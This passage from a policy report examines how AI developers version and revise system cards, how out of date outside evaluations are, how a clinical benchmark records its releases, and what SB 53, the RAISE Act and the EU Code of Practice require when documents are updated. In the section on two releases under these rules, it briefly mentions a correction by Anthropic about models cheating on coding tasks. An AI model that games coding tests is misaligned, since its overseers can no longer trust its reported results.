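For the most controlled comparison, the researchers read the same companies' answers on the same indicators side by side. They report examples instead of a new average. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025.

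#### Amazon's lost version numbers

One example concerns the information readers need to tell two models apart. In 2024 Amazon said that its cloud service labelled each Titan model with a version number, and promised to tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, though the service still assigned each model a lifecycle stage.

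The researchers count this as a regression, and it is one for a customer trying to match a safety score to a model. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because it involves two model families and the indicator's one-line definition now also covers how a company retires its models. Amazon may also still number its models without publishing its numbering rules.

Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI were the six companies without a disclosed versioning protocol in 2025. Yet all 13 companies earned the point for a change log. A company can therefore tell customers that a model has changed without giving them a reliable way to identify the model before and after the change.

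The Index also tested how much of this work software could do. For the six companies that sent no report, an AI agent built on Claude 4 searched for the same information as the researchers. On average, it found relevant material they had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on 8. The agent did best with policies scattered across many pages. It did worst on training data and computing power, which the researchers attribute to having to read a few documents, such as model cards, in depth. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people still had to check everything.

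### How old the outside evidence is

Independent tests could replace a developer's missing scores, but they tend to arrive late. Iacono examined 40 studies and reports, published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026, that tested at least one named AI model. For each, he counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the study's publication.

| Type of publication | Number | Median age of the newest model |
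|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

The models' ages ranged from 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the models tested. Only three studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer model. Preprints usually tested newer models, but three that appeared on the same day in July 2026 used models that were 455 to 722 days old.

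The median of 281 days is long compared with the life of a ChatGPT model. A study of GPT-5's fast model from 7 August 2025 that took that long would have come out on 15 May 2026. By then OpenAI had documented five later versions of the model.

Only seven of the 40 studies identified a model precisely, for example by a dated version. The others used names such as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4o". Even if one of those studies measured the same behaviour as a system card, a reader couldn't be sure which row of the developer's table to compare it with.

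Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover a wide variety of tasks, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. He coded all of them himself, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and nobody checked the coding independently. His measure also favors the studies, because it is based on the newest model in each one, even if most of the experiments used older models.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit, found the same pattern with a different measure. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and was able to score 12,668 of them. The score was how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time, on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many capability tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about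 four points a year.

The size of that gap depends on estimated test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available state when the authors ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that state the date and whose models have an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those authors may have been more careful in general, but the difference suggests that missing dates make the literature look more outdated than it is, or at least make its age hard to measure.

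Neither audit checked whether old results are wrong. A test of a model from 2024 remains good evidence about that model. Iacono advises keeping the original result and publishing updates as dated additions "rather than silent replacements". This approach would suit system cards equally well.

### A benchmark that states which scores are comparable

Some outside testers keep the records that a comparison requires. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine. He lists the date and changes for every release of the benchmark, and states that a score is comparable only with scores from the same release or from a later one that just added models. The last column of the table below applies that rule.

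| Release | Date (2026) | What changed | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12–13 July | First run, with ten models | – |
| 1.1 | 6–7 September | Fifteen models added; two questions changed to multiple choice | – |
| 1.2 | 7 September | Nine more questions changed; every model tested again on them | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 9 October | Two models added | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 13 October | One model added | 1.2 and 1.3 |
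| 1.4.1 | 23 October | One answer corrected and old responses marked again | – |

Epstein made the questions multiple choice because models had been losing points for correct answers in unexpected wording, such as "the entire limb" where the answer key had "entire_limb". Between releases 1.1 and 1.2, every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, although he hadn't switched to newer models. Some of the rise may have come from easier questions, since a model could now recognise the answer in a list. Gemini 3.8 Flash was statistically indistinguishable from all the more expensive models in release 1.1, but clearly behind the top two in 1.2.

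Adding models can also change old scores. Epstein originally left out any question that no model could answer, assuming it was unclear. When a newly added model answered one of these questions, it returned to the test and counted against every earlier model that had failed it. In release 1.1, this effect and the two rewritten questions changed the July scores by up to about 1.4 points.

The last release corrected Epstein's own mistake. One question was about how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. His answer key used a 2017 review, but the national guideline had changed in 2020, so he had marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. Because he had kept every response, he could mark them again without rerunning the models, some of which might no longer have been available. The correction moved each model's score by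 0.7 points.

A single doctor wrote all the answers in AusClinBench, and nobody has reviewed them independently. Epstein also raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, though he discloses this and reports that the leading model's result would be undecided under either mark. Despite these weaknesses, his release notes are more useful than the unexplained warning about comparability in Google's model cards.

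#### Converting old scores into new ones

A more ambitious solution would be to translate scores from an old test to its replacement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with two versions of the time horizon measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Seven models had results on both versions.

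Costa found that a model with twice another's time horizon under the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's under the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.6. If the new version had changed every time horizon by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed at 2, which the interval only just excludes. So a reader can't take the change in one model's score and apply it to the rest.

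Seven models are also too few to detect small distortions reliably. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion on that scale would take about 31 models with results on both versions, assuming the same amount of noise and a similar spread of scores. OpenAI's May and August 2026 content tables have two models in common.

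## What laws and registries require when a document is updated

Trackers and archives can miss documents, but a law could require developers to date their changes and keep their old documents. Three sets of rules now cover safety documents for the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws have almost the same wording on this subject, so the table treats them together.

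| Question | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new or revised document? | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Relevant changes to the documentation; material changes to the risk; for the most capable models, usually the passing of six months |
| Must the developer date or explain its changes? | Only changes to its general safety framework need an explanation | Yes, in its risk report, with a version number |
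| Must it keep earlier versions? | No | Yes for model documentation, until ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Can the public see them? | The current report, yes; earlier versions only if the developer leaves them up | Usually only a summary |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A point release built on a frontier model is therefore also a frontier model, however little extra training it took. Whether it needs a report depends on whether it counts as "substantially modified".

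The Legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in its framework for managing catastrophic risk how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can therefore each set a different test, and the same amount of retraining could require a report from one but not another.

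There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose their own test for which updates count, since a fixed legal threshold would be hard to write for changes as different as new training data, new tools and a new system prompt. A large developer also has to comply with its own framework, so the state can hold it to the test it publishes. But a developer can choose a test that few updates would meet. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain their test at all.

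SB 53 also limits what the report must cover. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this counts as the report. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Hate, harassment, hallucination and emotional reliance fall outside that definition, so a developer could drop its tests for them from its cards without breaking this law.

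SB 53's rules on later changes apply mainly to the framework. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The law has no such rule for the transparency report, so a developer that edits a published score doesn't have to date the edit, explain it or keep the old figure. The law also doesn't set how long the report must stay online.

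The law requires a developer that redacts part of a document, for example to protect a trade secret, to justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement does not cover replacing one score with another, because that is not a redaction.

According to the Legislature's summary of SB 53, an older California law also requires developers to post documentation about training data before they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one. A single update could therefore require a document under each law.

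### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The rewritten New York law, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's rules on the release report, the framework and redactions almost word for word, including the undefined term "substantially modified". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original law had no equivalent of the release report.

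The original version of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had stronger record-keeping rules. It would have required a large developer to keep a full copy of its safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", and to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Both duties would have lasted while the model was in use and for five years afterward.

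The test records would have been especially useful for comparing releases, because a developer or regulator could have used them to run an old test on a new model years later and separate changes in the model from changes in the test. But the public would not have seen them, since the developer only had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The amendment gave the public a report on each major release but removed the duty to keep a dated history. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

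New York could still restore some of this by regulation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to consider further "reporting or publication requirements". A changelog or a public archive of old reports seems to fit that power, though the act lists neither as an example.

Each large developer will also have to file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years or after a material change. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, but not test results.

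### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of its chapters deal with updated documents.

The first covers nearly all general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to revise a model's documentation when relevant information changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model". A point release can therefore trigger a revision whether or not the change was substantial. Signatories must also keep previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

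The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a longer period, with the ten years starting when the developer withdrew the model. For a model that stays on sale for three years, the final wording shortens the period by three years. It also requires developers to keep late revisions for less time than early ones, since they need to keep a version replaced in the ninth year for only one more year. The chapter doesn't settle whether an updated version of a model restarts the ten-year period.

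Few people have a right to read these documents. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, can request them for itself or for national authorities. Companies that build products on the model receive the parts meant for them. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing any of the information. The chapter entitles the AI Office and these companies to the most up-to-date information but gives them no express right to older versions. The AI Office could probably obtain an old version as "additional information" if it needed one for its work. A company that wanted an old version to compare last year's model with this year's would have a weaker claim.

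The second chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Before release, a signatory has to send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The examples include:

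- further training that materially changes what the model can do
- access to more tools, or more computing power when the model is in use
- serious incidents involving the model or a similar one
- developments that weaken the earlier tests or materially improve testing methods

The second example could apply to OpenAI's Pro variants, which use the same weights with more computation. The last example could apply to a saturated test, even if the model had not changed.

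If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

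The chapter requires each updated report to include a changelog that explains how and why the report changed, with a date and a version number. The report also has to describe the model versions on the market and how test scores compare across versions and settings. These requirements give readers more of the information they need to compare two releases than either state law does. But the chapter doesn't require the developer to run old versions on new tests, so the comparison could still have gaps.

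Signatories must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The summary needs high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but doesn't have to include the changelog. The chapter also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Unlike the Transparency chapter, it doesn't mention previous versions, although the AI Office would already have received each report.

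### Two releases under these rules

Claude Opus 4.1 and the August version of GPT-5.6 show how the rules might work, assuming they all applied on release day and both models were above the legal thresholds.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than the last model it had tested comprehensively. If Anthropic had applied the same standard to "substantially modified", SB 53 might not have required a report. Opus 4.1 could arguably count as a "new" model because it had its own name and number, but SB 53 defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified".

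If a report had been due, Anthropic's addendum would probably have met the requirement for summaries of catastrophic-risk tests, because it gives new results on biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It is less clear whether an addendum could supply the other required items by referring to the older card. SB 53 lets a developer include them in "a larger document" but doesn't address a report split between two documents.

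Neither state law would clearly have required Anthropic's September correction, because cheating on coding tasks is not a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. The laws come closer to covering the error in the Claude 4 card's biology chart, since both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, which would probably cover an honest mistake at the time of publication. Neither law specifies whether the exemption would still apply if the developer found the error and left the chart online.

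Under the EU's Transparency chapter, Anthropic would have had to document Opus 4.1, either as an updated version of Opus 4 or as a separate model. If it was an updated version, Anthropic would also have had to keep the earlier documentation. Anthropic would have needed a new risk report only if the model's capabilities or behaviour had changed materially. The developer again makes that judgement first, but the AI Office could have checked it against the original report, which must state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

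The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol raises a different problem, because SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier model to use in deciding whether a change is substantial. OpenAI considered the August version similar enough to the July version to reuse some of the July results, but it was a new model compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI published a document with biology and cybersecurity results on release day, so it would probably have complied whichever model was used for comparison, even without the content table.

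The May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant are harder to judge because neither has a known card of its own. SB 53 was already in force, so OpenAI needed a transparency report for each update that was a substantial modification under the company's framework, but not otherwise. A change in content scores alone isn't enough to determine whether an update was a substantial modification.

The July and August versions of Sol would probably count as one model under the EU Code, since its glossary says a model can have versions "fine-tuned for different purposes". OpenAI's report to the AI Office would then have to describe both versions and compare their scores on tests of systemic risk. Customers who use both would have no right to see that comparison.

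### A living record that keeps its past

Medicine has long had a public record that people can edit without erasing earlier versions. ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, has entries for hundreds of thousands of studies. A trial's sponsor or lead researcher describes the plan, including the primary outcome, which is the main measurement the trial will use to judge a treatment. If they revise the entry, it keeps the same identifier, and a history page lists the dated versions and lets readers compare any two.

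This is partly a legal requirement. A 2007 US law requires the National Institutes of Health to keep the earlier information when most registration details are updated, and to let users track the changes. The exceptions include recruitment status and contact details. None of the three sets of AI rules gives the public an equivalent.

A trial's registry history lets outsiders check whether researchers changed its goal. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2014) covers interventional trials registered by 25 October 2012. It compares the date of any change to the originally registered primary outcome with the trial's start and end dates. Of 89,204 trials, 28,229 (31.6%) had a changed primary outcome. Industry-funded trials had 1.36 times the odds of a change that other trials had, and 1.84 times the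 odds of a change after the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome.

Late changes are the most worrying, because researchers who have seen the data could switch to an outcome that makes the treatment look better. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because it counted any change, and a clearer description of the same measurement could count as much as a new measurement. The study could cover tens of thousands of trials only because the registry had kept the earlier entries in a standard form.

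A similar archive for system cards could solve the problems of finding old copies and dating edits. It would need a permanent identifier for each document, a date for each version and a host other than the developer. The host wouldn't have to vouch for the results, just as ClinicalTrials.gov staff review entries for obvious problems but don't certify that a trial is sound. Comparing versions automatically would be harder than it is for clinical trials, because trial entries have standard fields while system cards are long documents in different formats.

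The larger difference is that a trial's sponsor is supposed to register its plan before the results are known, whereas a developer writes its system card after the tests. Readers can compare the registered plan with the reported results to see whether the researchers switched outcomes. The registry also holds summary results for many trials. An archive of system cards would show that OpenAI or Anthropic had changed a score after publication, but not that it had run a test and left it out of the first version. To detect that, outsiders would also need a dated list of planned tests from before the developer saw the results, and none of the three sets of rules requires developers to publish one for each model.
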